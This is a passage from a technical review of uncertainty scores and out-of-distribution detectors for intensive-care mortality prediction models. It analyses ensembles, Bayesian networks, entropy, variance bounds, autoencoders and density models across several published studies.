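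Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods can't reliably identify out-of-domain data. Their theorem alone doesn't prove this. It rules out a score that keeps rising with distance, but a constant score can still be high, and they don't establish how its level depends on the diversity of the networks. The warning fails only if the networks' predictions also move in the same direction, which they usually will if the training data show a clear trend.

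This also suggests why the anchored ensemble did well. The random anchors should give the members' coefficients for an uninformative feature more or less random signs. If the signs were fully random, all five members would agree in only one case in 16. Because the 588 features overlap, many of their individual coefficients are poorly determined, and a test that corrupts features at random will mostly hit these. If this explanation is right, the anchored ensemble should do worse when the corrupted feature has a strong and obvious link with death, such as a patient's worst coma score, but the published results are averages over 100 features and can't be used to check this.

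Ulmer and Cinà's plots of artificial data with two features fit this explanation. A single network, MC dropout and a plain ensemble all had large, open areas of constant certainty extending away from the data. These areas were less apparent in the anchored ensemble. Averaging several ordinary networks mainly widens the strip of uncertainty along the boundary between the classes, because that boundary falls in a slightly different place for each network.

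The theorem explains corrupted records much better than it explains the failures on held-out patient groups. It describes what happens when a value grows without limit, but a patient with renal failure has no values 45 standard deviations from the mean. It also doesn't cover features that take only a few values, like the components of the coma scale. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether it extends to GELUs, the smoothed ReLUs that many recent networks use.

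### Transformers that agree with each other

The networks in these experiments were small and worked from summary statistics. Lindenmeyer and colleagues' 2024 study used transformers that took hourly measurements as input, on the standard MIMIC-III cohort. An ensemble of 33 transformers had a mortality AUROC of 0.868, and a transformer with two Bayesian layers near its output had 0.862. Both were well calibrated. If better mortality models always produced better uncertainty scores, the scores from these two should have been good.

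The study's main test discarded the half of the ordinary test patients with the highest uncertainty and recalculated the mortality AUROC for the rest. With mutual information as the uncertainty score, the AUROC rose by 0.056 for the ensemble and 0.037 for the Bayesian transformer. With predictive entropy, it rose by 0.075 and 0.073, respectively. The study didn't include any held-out patient groups.

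Lindenmeyer and colleagues suspected that mutual information helped only because it is usually higher for patients with mid-range risk. To check, they grouped the predictions by risk and compared patients only within each group. The gain shrank to 0.014 for the ensemble and 0.002 for the Bayesian transformer. Among patients with similar predicted risk, disagreement between the networks was almost no help in identifying wrong predictions.

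They also measured disagreement between the logits, before the last step squeezes them into probabilities. It was largest for patients with extreme risks, just as in the heart rate example. Discarding the patients with the greatest disagreement lowered the AUROC, by 0.056 and 0.092, because it removed the clearest cases first. Within bins of similar risk, it made practically no difference. Disagreement between logits grows with distance from the training data instead of vanishing, so a score based on it might still catch a heart rate of 900, but it did not help identify errors on ordinary patients.

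They attribute this confidence to the sampled networks being too similar. Training rewards a network only for fitting the data, so it does not encourage the network to keep spare capacity for behaving unpredictably elsewhere. In gaps between the data, the network interpolates in the simplest way. They illustrate this with clusters of points arranged along a line, alternately high and low. When they removed some clusters, the network joined the remaining neighbours with straight lines. If every network in an ensemble does this, their predictions all agree in the gap, although there is no data there to support them.

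The argument is plausible, but the study's experiments don't fully support its conclusion that these methods can't reliably recognise out-of-distribution samples. All the patients came from one cohort, in which a lack of similar training patients may have caused few of the errors. The straight-line argument also applies less strictly to transformers than to simple ReLU networks, because a transformer's attention layers, which relate its inputs to one another, are not piecewise linear.

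In a follow-up, *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025) tested unfamiliar records directly by replacing measurements in MIMIC-III records with either random numbers or measurements from other patients. They set the warning threshold so that 30% of unaltered test patients exceeded it. An ensemble of eight transformers missed 1.6% of the records with random numbers and 33.7% of those with swapped measurements. A network designed to account for distance from the training data missed 0.6% and 22.3%, with nearly the same mortality AUROC.

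A random score would have missed 70% of the altered records at this threshold, so the ensemble did much better than chance. If the scores of both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, missing 33.7% would correspond to a detection AUROC of about 0.75. The random numbers had ordinary magnitudes and were unusual only in their pattern, which may be why they didn't produce the false confidence seen in the 2020 experiments. The ensemble still failed to flag some patients whose records were more than half noise. The swapped records are harder to interpret, because exchanging one normal heart rate for another changes almost nothing, while other swaps may create patients who couldn't exist.

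### Would a better posterior help?

A defender of Bayesian methods can reply that all these experiments used crude approximations of the posterior. A plain ensemble isn't a sample from a posterior, and Bayes by Backprop treats the weights as independent. Networks sampled from the exact posterior might differ as much as the training data allow.

Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, accept part of this reply. They trained three kinds of model on 7,664 men with prostate cancer to predict death from the disease within 13 years. All three had an AUROC of 0.86, but the ensemble and the Bayesian network gave biased estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Blattmann and colleagues point out that very different weights can produce nearly the same predictions. They recommend putting the prior on the function that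 the network computes, for example by requiring uncertainty to grow with distance from known patients.

The heart rate example shows why the prior matters more here than the accuracy of the posterior. Suppose the exact posterior for the heart rate coefficient is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.08, similar to the spread of the three models. A draw from it is negative about once in 10,000 times, so a hundred perfectly sampled models would almost certainly all predict death at 900 beats a minute, with close to zero disagreement. The data have settled the direction of the trend among ordinary patients, but all the models wrongly assume that the trend continues in a straight line for ever. Drawing more samples from the posterior cannot reveal this mistake. A more accurate posterior would help with features whose direction is not settled by the data, as the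 anchors seem to do.

Dropping the assumption that the trend continues in a straight line can lose useful predictions, because that assumption is sometimes right. A patient whose blood pressure is lower than any in the training data is probably in great danger. A model that extrapolates will predict a high risk for this patient. If a model instead returns to an average risk with a wide margin, its output indicates only that the training data has no comparable cases.

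### Clipping implausible values

A hospital can handle extreme inputs, such as a heart rate of 900, much more simply by clipping them, which means replacing any value beyond a set limit with the limit itself. Hein and colleagues note that confidence can become arbitrarily high only if the inputs are unbounded, and clipping bounds them.

With a limit of 250, the three models treat the mistyped heart rate of 900 as 250. Their average predicted risk is 66% and their standard deviation is 0.157, so a warning would probably appear. The prediction is still wrong, since the true heart rate of 90 gives an average risk of 13%. It would be better to reject the value and ask the nurse to check it, which a simple range check can do without an uncertainty score. Ruhe and colleagues' filter for extreme values would have deleted the 900 but kept a 250.

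A model can still saturate when each feature is clipped separately, because the features' contributions add up. If 20 features each lie two standard deviations from the mean in the direction that raises risk, and each has a coefficient of size 0.2 per standard deviation, they add 8 to the logit. With an intercept of −2, the predicted risk is 0.998, even though every value would pass a range check.

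Plausible errors also get through, such as a heart rate of 90 typed as 190, which is believable in an intensive care unit. So do real patients whose values are each realistic but occur in a combination that the training data lack. Lindenmeyer and colleagues argued in 2024 that recognising such patients may matter more in medicine than catching absurd entries, and their straight-line argument applies to these patients. A patient who falls between two familiar groups passes every range check, and networks that have all learned the same line between the groups will predict the same risk.

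## Why uncertainty about death is not the same as unfamiliarity

Uncertainty scores can also fail for patients whose measurements are all ordinary, because the scores depend heavily on the predicted risk of death, which is a poor indicator of whether the training data included similar patients.

Suppose a model trained on hundreds of septic shock cases predicts a 45% risk of death for a 75-year-old man with septic shock. For a 30-year-old woman whose disease is absent from the training data, it predicts a 3% risk because her blood pressure and coma score are normal. Predictive entropy is highest at a risk of 50%, so it is higher for the man (0.688 nats) than for the woman (0.135 nats). A warning based on entropy would flag the man and miss the woman, although she is the out-of-domain patient.

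Most intensive care patients survive, so a calibrated model gives most of them a low risk of death. The patients with the highest entropy are therefore mostly very ill people of a familiar kind. An unfamiliar group with few deaths, such as the elective admissions in the 2020 tests, will tend to have low entropy.

### Class weighting and calibration

Changing how the model is trained can move the entropy peak. Meijerink and colleagues gave each death in a training batch a weight equal to the number of survivors in the batch divided by the number of deaths. At the cohort's death rate of 13.2%, this weight is about 6.6. A network that fits the weighted data well multiplies the true odds of death by the weight, so it predicts 50% for a patient whose true risk is 13.2%. The table shows the effect on entropy for an otherwise perfect network.

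| True risk | Entropy without weighting | Predicted risk with weighting | Entropy with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.056 | 6% | 0.233 |
| 3.4% | 0.148 | 19% | 0.483 |
| 13.2% | 0.391 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 87% | 0.391 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 96% | 0.157 |

Without weighting, a patient with a true risk of 50% has much higher entropy than one with a true risk of 3.4%. Weighting reverses this order, even though it doesn't change how familiar either patient is.

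This explains why weighting reversed the result when Meijerink and colleagues left out uncertain predictions. With weighting, the most confident predictions were for a fairly balanced mix of patients who would obviously survive and patients who would obviously die, and these two groups are easy to tell apart.

The weight also changes when researchers hold out a group. Holding out emergency admissions leaves only elective patients, whose death rate is 3.4%, and raises the weight to about 28. An elective patient with a true risk of 0.5% then gets a predicted risk of 12%, while an emergency patient with a true risk of 5% gets 60% and much higher entropy. This may be how weighting made emergency admissions easier to detect in that study than in the one by Ulmer and colleagues.

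Weighted predictions are too high to read as risks, so Meijerink and colleagues corrected them with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to the logits using separate patients. To undo a weight of 6.6, it would subtract about 1.9 from every logit. This leaves the order of the risks, and therefore the mortality AUROC, unchanged, but moves the entropy peak back to a true risk of 50%. A hospital therefore has to decide whether to compute entropy before or after the correction. If it computes entropy before, a patient whose displayed risk is 13% can have the highest possible uncertainty score.

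### A cap on disagreement

Scores that measure disagreement between sampled networks also depend on the predicted risk. Let *m* be the mean of the sampled risks *p*₁ to *p*ₖ. Every risk lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than the risk itself. The mean of the squares therefore can't exceed *m*. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so

variance ≤ *m* − *m*² = *m*(1 − *m*)

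When an ensemble's mean predicted risk is 1%, the variance of its predictions can't exceed 0.0099, so their standard deviation can't exceed about 0.10. An ensemble reaches this limit only if one network in a hundred predicts certain death and the other 99 predict certain survival. With five networks and the same mean, the largest possible standard deviation is only 0.02, which occurs when one network predicts 5% and the other four predict zero.

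Scores for low-risk patients are usually well below the cap. The sigmoid function has a slope of *p*(1 − *p*), so a small spread in the logits produces a much smaller spread in the risks when the risk is near 0 or 1. The last column below assumes that the logits have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Mean risk | Largest possible standard deviation | Largest possible with five networks | Approximate standard deviation for this logit spread |
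|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (newborns' death rate) | 0.104 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| 8.4% (adults' death rate) | 0.277 | 0.168 | 0.038 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.447 | 0.125 |

If a model predicted the newborns' risk correctly, the maximum possible disagreement among its predictions would be much lower for them than for the adults it was trained on.

But the cap on variance depends on the predicted risk, and the network's predictions for newborns were far too high. In the experiment by Toure and Stephens, the newborns' predicted risks allowed an average variance of at least 0.157. The actual average was 0.024, compared with 0.014 for adults. The cap therefore can't explain why the score missed many of the newborns in this test. It matters more for an unfamiliar patient whose predicted risk is too low.

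### The 2019 safety argument

Ruhe and colleagues used the same inequality to argue that Bayesian uncertainty makes a model safer. They began with a known result, the Bhatia–Davis inequality, which limits the variance of any set of numbers with a fixed minimum and maximum. For risks between 0 and 1, it gives the cap above. Solving it for the mean shows that, with a variance of *V*, the mean risk must satisfy

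½ − ½√(1 − 4*V*) ≤ *m* ≤ ½ + ½√(1 − 4*V*)

The cross-entropy loss is −ln *m* for a patient who dies and −ln(1 − *m*) for one who survives. The limits on *m* are symmetrical around 50%, so in both cases

−ln(½ + ½√(1 − 4*V*)) ≤ loss ≤ −ln(½ − ½√(1 − 4*V*))

At a variance of 0.1, the square root is 0.775 and the mean risk must lie between 11.3% and 88.7%.

| Variance | Smallest possible loss (nats) | Largest possible loss (nats) |
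|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 2.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.60 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 0 | no limit |

Ruhe and colleagues reasoned that patients far from the training data would produce high variance, which would keep the loss away from extreme values. An ordinary network can be confidently wrong about such patients, but they wrote that the bound makes this impossible for a Bayesian network. They added that the learned distribution over weights must be close to the true posterior, because otherwise wrong predictions can still have low uncertainty, so they also tested the idea on patients.

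The bound is correct, but it holds for any set of numbers between 0 and 1, including random ones, so it can't show that a network's variance rises when a patient is unfamiliar. That rise is an assumption of the argument, and even an exact posterior doesn't guarantee it, because the sampled networks can all extrapolate the same trend and give similar predictions.

The bound also implies that a loss above 4.6 is possible only if the variance is below 0.01. The worst errors, in which a patient dies after a predicted risk of 1% or less, therefore always occur at low variance. In the network of Toure and Stephens, 0.01 is below the average variance for familiar adults, so a warning threshold above that average would miss every error of this size.

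Ruhe and colleagues' 2019 plot of each patient's predicted risk against the variance illustrates this. The points formed a crescent, with low variance at both ends of the risk scale and a wide range of variances in the middle. The newborns formed the same crescent, though their average variance was higher.

### Dividing the variance by the mean

Toure and Stephens try to correct for the cap by dividing the variance of each outcome's predicted probability by twice its mean:

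*C*(death) = *V*/(2*m*)  and  *C*(survival) = *V*/(2(1 − *m*))

The variance *V* is the same for death and survival because their probabilities always sum to 1.

The formula approximates the mutual information, which is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the sampled networks' predictions. Near the mean *m*, a parabola approximates the entropy curve. An outcome with probability *p* contributes −*p* ln *p* to the entropy, and the second derivative of this term is −1/*p*. Averaging the parabola over the sampled networks removes the linear term because deviations from the mean cancel out. The average entropy is therefore lower than the entropy of the mean by approximately *V*/(2*m*) + *V*/(2(1 − *m*)), where *V* is the variance of the networks' predictions.

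For two outcomes, the sum simplifies to *V*/(2*m*(1 − *m*)), which is half the ratio of the networks' variance to the largest variance possible for that mean. A patient with a mean risk of 1% can therefore score as high as one with a mean risk of 50%, which is impossible with the variance alone. At a mean risk of 1%, mutual information can't exceed 0.056 nats, the entropy of the mean prediction, while the new score can reach nearly 0.5.

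The correction is only partial for the usual kind of disagreement between networks. With the same small spread in the logits, the variance is about 640 times as large at a risk of 50% as at 1%, and the new score is still about 25 times as large. A low-risk patient therefore gets the same score as a higher-risk one only if the networks' logits differ much more.

The approximation is least accurate when a few networks differ sharply from the rest, so Toure and Stephens also compute a measure of skewness and treat values above 0.3 as a warning. In the newborn test, the medians were all below 0.08. The new score was therefore almost the same as mutual information, with newborn averages of 0.0601 and 0.0598, which explains why it improved detection so little.

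The separate scores for the two outcomes appear to show where the newborns differed:

| Score | Adult mean | Newborn mean | Ratio | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.014 | 0.030 | 2.15 | 0.773 |
| Death | 0.022 | 0.029 | 1.30 | 0.740 |
| Sum | 0.038 | 0.060 | 1.62 | 0.815 |

Most of the newborn signal was in the survival score. Toure and Stephens conclude that a detector should use all outcomes, because nobody knows in advance which one an unfamiliar group will affect. They attribute the smaller rise in the death score to low variance among the samples for that outcome. But the variance is the same for both outcomes, and on average it was higher for newborns than for adults.

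The formulas suggest a different explanation. For any patient, the survival score divided by the sum of the two scores equals *m*, the predicted risk of death. Dividing the group averages therefore gives an average predicted risk, weighted towards patients with higher scores, of about 38% for adults and 50% for newborns. The survival score rose more because the network predicted a higher risk of death for the babies who contributed most to the scores. With two outcomes, the separate scores contain no information beyond their sum and the predicted risk.

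### Detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar patients

A score can identify wrong predictions well but still fail to identify unfamiliar patients. Ruhe and colleagues found that an ordinary network's output probability identified errors about as well as a Bayesian network's uncertainty did, but was no better than guessing at detecting newborns.

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* also tests both finding errors and detecting newborns, and the two rankings differ. The low-rank network that started from an ordinary network's trained weights came second of six at finding errors but fourth at detecting newborns. The ensemble, which predicted deaths best, came fifth at finding errors. The error scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, which tend to rise when a model makes more mistakes, so they need to be compared with care. The single network's score of 0.145 is its share of wrong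 predictions, since its mutual information is zero for every patient. The low-rank network scored 0.540, but part of that gap could come from its having a higher error rate.

Unusual patients can also be easy to predict. When Meijerink and colleagues left out the patients whose data their autoencoder reconstructed worst, the network's AUROC for predicting mortality in the remaining patients fell slightly. They think some of the excluded patients were so ill that their deaths were easy to predict.

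Even for finding errors alone, the best score depends on how the network was trained. Toure and Stephens tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to grade eye damage caused by diabetes. They set aside the 20% of images with the most uncertain predictions and counted how many of the remaining serious cases the network had graded as mild or healthy. With their low-rank Bayesian network, mutual information left 33.9% of these cases misgraded, and predictive entropy left 40.1%. A score that used only the serious grades did better, at 30.2%. With MC dropout, predictive entropy did best, at 29.4%, compared with 45.9% for mutual information. A hospital can't assume a score that worked with one kind of network will work with another.

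### The case against using predictions to detect unfamiliar data

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this mismatch is fundamental. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels is right, but detection requires knowing whether the input came from a different population. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a dog if the airplane has the features that distinguish dogs from cats, because training did not reward the network for learning what else makes an airplane different.

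The evidence comes from images and text. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, some familiar pictures show several objects, so more than one label could be right. Networks were uncertain about these pictures, and their uncertainty separated them from unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as they were about familiar pictures. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

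Li and colleagues extend the criticism to epistemic uncertainty. They argue that unlimited familiar data would remove all uncertainty about a model's weights, and with it the disagreement in predictions, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They demonstrated this with a network that had a Bayesian final layer and classified images of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the network got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs and approached the performance of a network with fixed weights.

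This argument is too general. More data settle only the weights that affect predictions on those data, so a Bayesian model should remain uncertain about the weight of a blood test that had the same value for every training patient. The argument does apply when an unfamiliar patient has a new combination of ordinary values and the training data have settled the weights for each value.

The same criticism applies to methods that model the data directly. They estimate *p*(*x*), how common an input is among familiar cases, but the probability that an input is unfamiliar also depends on how common it is among unfamiliar cases. Li and colleagues give an example with one measurement. Familiar values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar values one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under the most accurate model of the familiar data, −2 and 2 are equally unusual,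 although −2 almost certainly belongs to a familiar case. A badly wrong model centred far below zero would detect the unfamiliar values better. In practice, nobody knows in advance in which direction the next unfamiliar patients will differ.

The results on patients support much of the argument. Scores that depend on the predicted risk performed close to chance for most held-out groups of adults, and the ordinary network's failure on newborns shows that uncertainty about death can be unrelated to unfamiliarity. But the Bayesian network did better on the same babies, so disagreement can carry some information about unfamiliarity. The argument shows that a score isn't guaranteed to work, but it may still work for some groups.

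### Warnings about bad predictions

The best reply is that doctors need warnings about bad predictions more than about unusual patients. Meijerink and colleagues defended their ensemble this way, because its uncertainty tended to be higher for the groups for which it predicted badly.

Li and colleagues partly agree. They distinguish inputs from a new class, for which no available label is right, from inputs that belong to a familiar class but look different, such as images from another hospital. For the second kind, they write that users may prefer a model that keeps predicting well to one that flags the difference. Mortality prediction always involves the second kind, because every patient either dies or survives. They also found that training a network to be uncertain about a broad set of unrelated images reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

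One view is that a model needs to warn only about patients for whom its predictions are bad. The tests in which models were trained on MIMIC-III and applied to eICU, or the reverse, support this view, because the models still ranked patients well and warnings would have been a nuisance. The results for newborns also support it, since bad predictions came with higher uncertainty. The main evidence against it comes from the emergency admissions in the study by Ulmer and colleagues, where bad predictions came with almost no warning.

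Part of the pattern that Meijerink and colleagues found may also come from the patients' condition. When many patients in a group have intermediate risks, entropy is high and it is hard to rank those who die above those who survive, whether or not the model was trained on similar patients. When Lindenmeyer and colleagues compared ordinary patients with similar predicted risks, disagreement between networks was almost no help in finding errors. This weakens the reply, because a useful warning should add information beyond the risk the doctor already sees.

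Whether a prediction is bad also depends on how doctors use the model. Meijerink and colleagues distinguish classification, where the model predicts whether a patient will die, from risk prediction, where doctors use the probability itself. For patients like the two men with pneumonia, a risk of 50% is accurate, but a classifier would misclassify about half of them. A warning about these patients makes sense for classification but adds nothing to an accurate risk estimate.

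It is hard to check whether a model's risk predictions are less accurate when it is more uncertain. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts patients into ten bins by predicted risk and averages the gap between predicted and observed death rates. Errors within a bin can cancel out. If a model predicts 50% for two equally large groups whose true risks are 20% and 80%, the gap is zero, although the prediction is off by 30 percentage points for each group. Meijerink and colleagues found slightly lower calibration error among the more confident predictions, but the differences were too small for them to draw a conclusion.

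A better test would measure how much of the loss was avoidable. Even a perfect prediction has an average loss of 0.69 for patients with a true risk of 50%. If a model predicts a risk of 31.5% for newborns whose true risk is 1.1%, its average loss is 0.39, compared with 0.06 for a perfect prediction. Ranking the groups by loss would put the perfectly predicted patients first, even though only the newborns' predictions could be improved. Researchers could estimate the avoidable loss for a group by comparing models trained with and without that group. Neither 2020 study did this, so their results can't show whether uncertainty rises where better training data would have helped.

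## Detectors that examine the patient's data instead of the prediction

An input-based detector is a separate model that learns what the training patients' data look like, without their outcomes, and then scores how unusual a new patient's data are. Because it does not use the predicted risk of death, it can give a high score to a woman with an unfamiliar disease even if every mortality network predicts a risk of 1% for her.

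A range check also examines the data, but only one value at a time, so it can miss unusual combinations of values. Suppose that systolic blood pressure (the peak during a heartbeat) averages 120 in the training data, with a standard deviation of 20, and diastolic pressure (the low point between beats) averages 60, with a standard deviation of 12. The two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. Hypothetical patient A has a blood pressure of 150 over 78, and hypothetical patient B has 150 over 42. Both of A's values are 1.5 standard deviations above average, while B's systolic pressure is 1.5 standard deviations above average and B's diastolic pressure is 1.5 below.

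Each of these values is ordinary on its own, since about one training patient in 15 has a systolic pressure of 150 or more, and about one in 15 has a diastolic pressure of 42 or less. But if the pressures follow a joint normal distribution, only about one patient in a million has a systolic pressure this high relative to their diastolic pressure. The straight-line distance from the average patient is 2.12 for both A and B, so it doesn't reveal how rare this combination is.

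### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a patient's data into a short code and then tries to restore the data from it. Training minimises the difference between the original and the restored values. A short code can't hold everything, so the network has to rely on regularities among the training patients, and it should restore patients who break them less well. The score is the reconstruction error:

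score(*x*) = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

Here *x*ᵢ is the patient's *i*-th feature and *x̂*ᵢ is the restored value. For the two blood pressures, the best linear autoencoder with a one-number code stores the average of the two standardised values. It then uses that number to restore both. Patient A's code is 1.5, which restores both pressures exactly, so the error is 0. Patient B's code is 0, which restores each pressure to its own average value, so the error is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. The average error for training patients is 0.2.

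In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and the decoder reconstructs the data from random draws from those distributions. Training also penalises codes that differ greatly from a standard normal distribution. Meijerink and colleagues averaged the reconstruction error over ten draws per patient.

Reconstruction error has no upper limit, whereas a predicted risk can't exceed 1. If a typing error moves patient A's systolic pressure from 1.5 to 15 standard deviations above average, the code becomes 8.25 and the error rises from 0 to 91. But the linear autoencoder misses extreme values that follow the learned pattern. If both pressures are ten standard deviations above average, the error is 0.

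### Log-probability

A density model estimates how probable a patient's combination of values is among the training patients. Probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA) assumes that a few hidden components generate all the features, plus random noise of the same variance *σ*² in each. The features then follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and covariance *C* = *WW*ᵀ + *σ*²*I*, where *W* describes how the components affect the features and *I* is the identity matrix. The log-probability of a patient with *d* features is

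log *p*(*x*) = −½ [*d* ln 2π + ln |*C*| + (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ*C*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)]

A low log-probability marks an unusual patient. In the example, the variance is 1.8 in the direction where the pressures rise together and 0.2 in the direction where they move apart. A lies in the first direction and B in the second, so the last term is 4.5/1.8 = 2.5 for A and 4.5/0.2 = 22.5 for B. The log-probabilities are −2.6 and −12.6, which makes B's combination about 22,000 times less probable than A's. PPCA also detects extreme values that the autoencoder misses, since two pressures ten standard deviations above average have a log-probability of −57.

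A normalizing flow is a more flexible density model. It learns a reversible function *f* that turns the patients' data into a standard normal distribution, and computes

log *p*(*x*) = log *N*(*f*(*x*)) + ln |det(∂*f*/∂*x*)|

where *N* is the standard normal density and the last term corrects for how much *f* stretches or squeezes the space around the patient.

### Distance to the training patients

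The Mahalanobis distance, √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ*C*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)], measures how far a patient *x* is from the training average *μ*, relative to how much training patients vary in that direction, as given by their covariance matrix *C*. A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the *k*-th closest training patient, which requires no assumption about the shape of the data.

The local outlier factor adjusts this for local density by dividing the average density around the patient's *k* nearest neighbours by the density around the patient. An ordinary patient scores about 1, and an isolated one scores higher.

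The table compares the scores for A and B. The scores in the nearest-neighbour row are based on five hypothetical training patients at (−1.2, −0.9), (−0.5, −0.8), (0, 0.2), (0.7, 0.5) and (1.4, 1.6).

| Score | Patient A (150/78) | Patient B (150/42) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from the average | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 4.5 |
| Log-probability (PPCA) | −2.6 | −12.6 |
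| Mahalanobis distance | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| Distance to the nearest training patient | 0.14 | 2.12 |

### The 2020 results

Ulmer and colleagues tested an autoencoder that compressed the 588 features into 15 numbers, and PPCA with 15 components. Both detected records in which one value had been multiplied by a large factor, while most mortality models made more confident predictions on these records. They were also the best methods at telling MIMIC-III and eICU apart, whichever of the two they were trained on.

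Like the mortality models, these detectors did poorly on the held-out clinical groups other than newborns, though they avoided the worst failures. Ulmer and colleagues think the detectors did poorly because patients in these groups lie scattered among the training patients.

The choice of features probably matters too. The benchmark's variables don't include creatinine (the usual blood test of kidney function) or thyroid hormone. Without these, a detector can recognise patients with renal failure or thyroid disorders only by indirect effects on variables such as heart rate and blood pressure.

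Meijerink and colleagues' variational autoencoder did better. Unlike the ensemble, it had a detection AUROC above 0.5 for both emergency and elective admissions, which is good evidence that it measured how unfamiliar the patients were, not just how ill.

The detector also did much better than the mortality models on sex and ethnicity. But Meijerink and colleagues had kept height and weight, which Ulmer and colleagues dropped, and this could account for much of the difference between the studies in detecting men and women. Meijerink and colleagues also point out that a separate detector may be a second black box to explain to doctors, and that only a trial could measure its benefit.

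### Patients who are not ready to leave

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) advised developers to use density models instead of predictive uncertainty, and to test them on three kinds of patient: those outside fixed entry criteria such as age, those whose eligibility changes with treatment, and those with a new disease. The study used records from the Amsterdam University Medical Center and a model that predicts readmission or death after a patient leaves intensive care, so the in-domain patients were people on their last day in the unit.

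The team compared six detectors: an ordinary and a variational autoencoder, PPCA, a normalizing flow, the local outlier factor, and a network ending in a Gaussian process. The flow did best, distinguishing almost perfectly between patients four or five days from discharge and those on their last day. Its AUROC reached 0.97–0.98 for patients on drugs that support the heart and blood pressure, and was above 0.90 for patients with COVID-19. The autoencoders and PPCA scored above 0.70 on COVID-19. The detectors also tended to give higher scores to patients on a ventilator, although no feature directly indicated ventilator use.

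These figures are far higher than those for the 2020 groups, but the test was easier because the familiar patients were well enough to leave, while most of the unfamiliar ones were still seriously ill. A measure of severity might have separated the two groups nearly as well. Reversing the test, by training on ventilated patients and scoring those about to leave, would have shown whether the detectors measured more than severity.

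The flow detected both suspected and confirmed COVID-19 cases, with an AUROC above 0.90 for each. The records came from the same unit but through a separate national data collection, so differences in how the data were gathered may have contributed to this result. It is still encouraging, because a hospital would want to notice a change like COVID-19.

Zadorozhny and colleagues also recommend checking which features drive a detector's score. An autoencoder gives this directly because it computes an error for each feature. For other detectors they use SHAP, a method that divides a score among the features. Doctors can then judge whether the highest-scoring patients are medically unusual or just have a quirk in their records. The autoencoder and PPCA scored a patient and produced this explanation almost 30 times faster than the other detectors.

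### A wider comparison

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested seven density-based detectors and 17 that work with a trained mortality network. Several of the 17 measure how far apart patients are in the network's hidden values, the numbers it computes before the predicted risk. The table lists detection AUROCs for four density-based detectors and for the Mahalanobis distance in a residual network.

| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Autoencoder | PPCA | Flow | Local outlier factor | Mahalanobis distance |
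|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.874 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.965 | 0.967 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.969 |
| MIMIC-IV, cardiovascular unit | Other units | 0.794 | 0.751 | 0.318 | 0.735 | 0.740 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | Younger adults | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.516 | 0.553 | 0.554 |
| eICU, Caucasian | Other ethnic groups | 0.551 | 0.591 | 0.611 | 0.560 | 0.584 |
| eICU, over 70 | Younger adults | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.516 |

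The detectors in the first two rows perform much better than predictive uncertainty, including that of the same residual network. The mortality network's hidden values therefore contain information about how unfamiliar a patient is, which is lost in its predicted risk.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that detecting patients far from the training data is almost a solved problem. Their conclusion holds for telling these two databases apart, but the detectors may be responding partly to differences in how the hospitals record data.

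For age and ethnicity, the detectors were only slightly better than guessing. The best result for ethnicity, 0.611, is nearly the same as the 0.614 that Canevaro and colleagues reached with their newer method in 2025. For patients from other units, the autoencoder's 0.794 is only slightly above the 0.776 from a transformer's maximum class probability. In this benchmark, examining the data therefore clearly helps only with changes of database and corrupted values.

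The autoencoder trained on eICU scored 0.805 when one feature was corrupted by multiplying it by 10, and 0.900 when it was multiplied by 1,000. The score for a plain network's maximum class probability fell from 0.405 to 0.142. No detector came close to 1 even at a factor of 1,000. One possible reason is that some features, such as the standard deviation in a window with a single measurement, are exactly zero for many patients, and multiplying zero leaves it unchanged.

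### One autoencoder per hospital

Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, used autoencoders to compare hospitals. They studied 44,837 patients from three Dutch hospitals: Maasstad in Rotterdam, OLVG in Amsterdam, and the Amsterdam University Medical Center. For each hospital they trained one model to predict readmission or death within seven days of leaving intensive care, and one autoencoder to score how unusual patients were. They also trained one of each on the pooled data from Maasstad and OLVG.

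If two hospitals treat similar patients, their autoencoders should flag the same patients as unusual. Dam and colleagues measured this agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, and found values between 0.436 and 0.891. Differences in cardiac surgery explained much of the disagreement. About half the patients at OLVG and the academic hospital are cardiac surgery patients, while Maasstad doesn't perform cardiac surgery.

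| Patients scored | Autoencoders compared | Agreement, all patients | Without cardiac surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLVG | Maasstad and OLVG | 0.481 | 0.874 |
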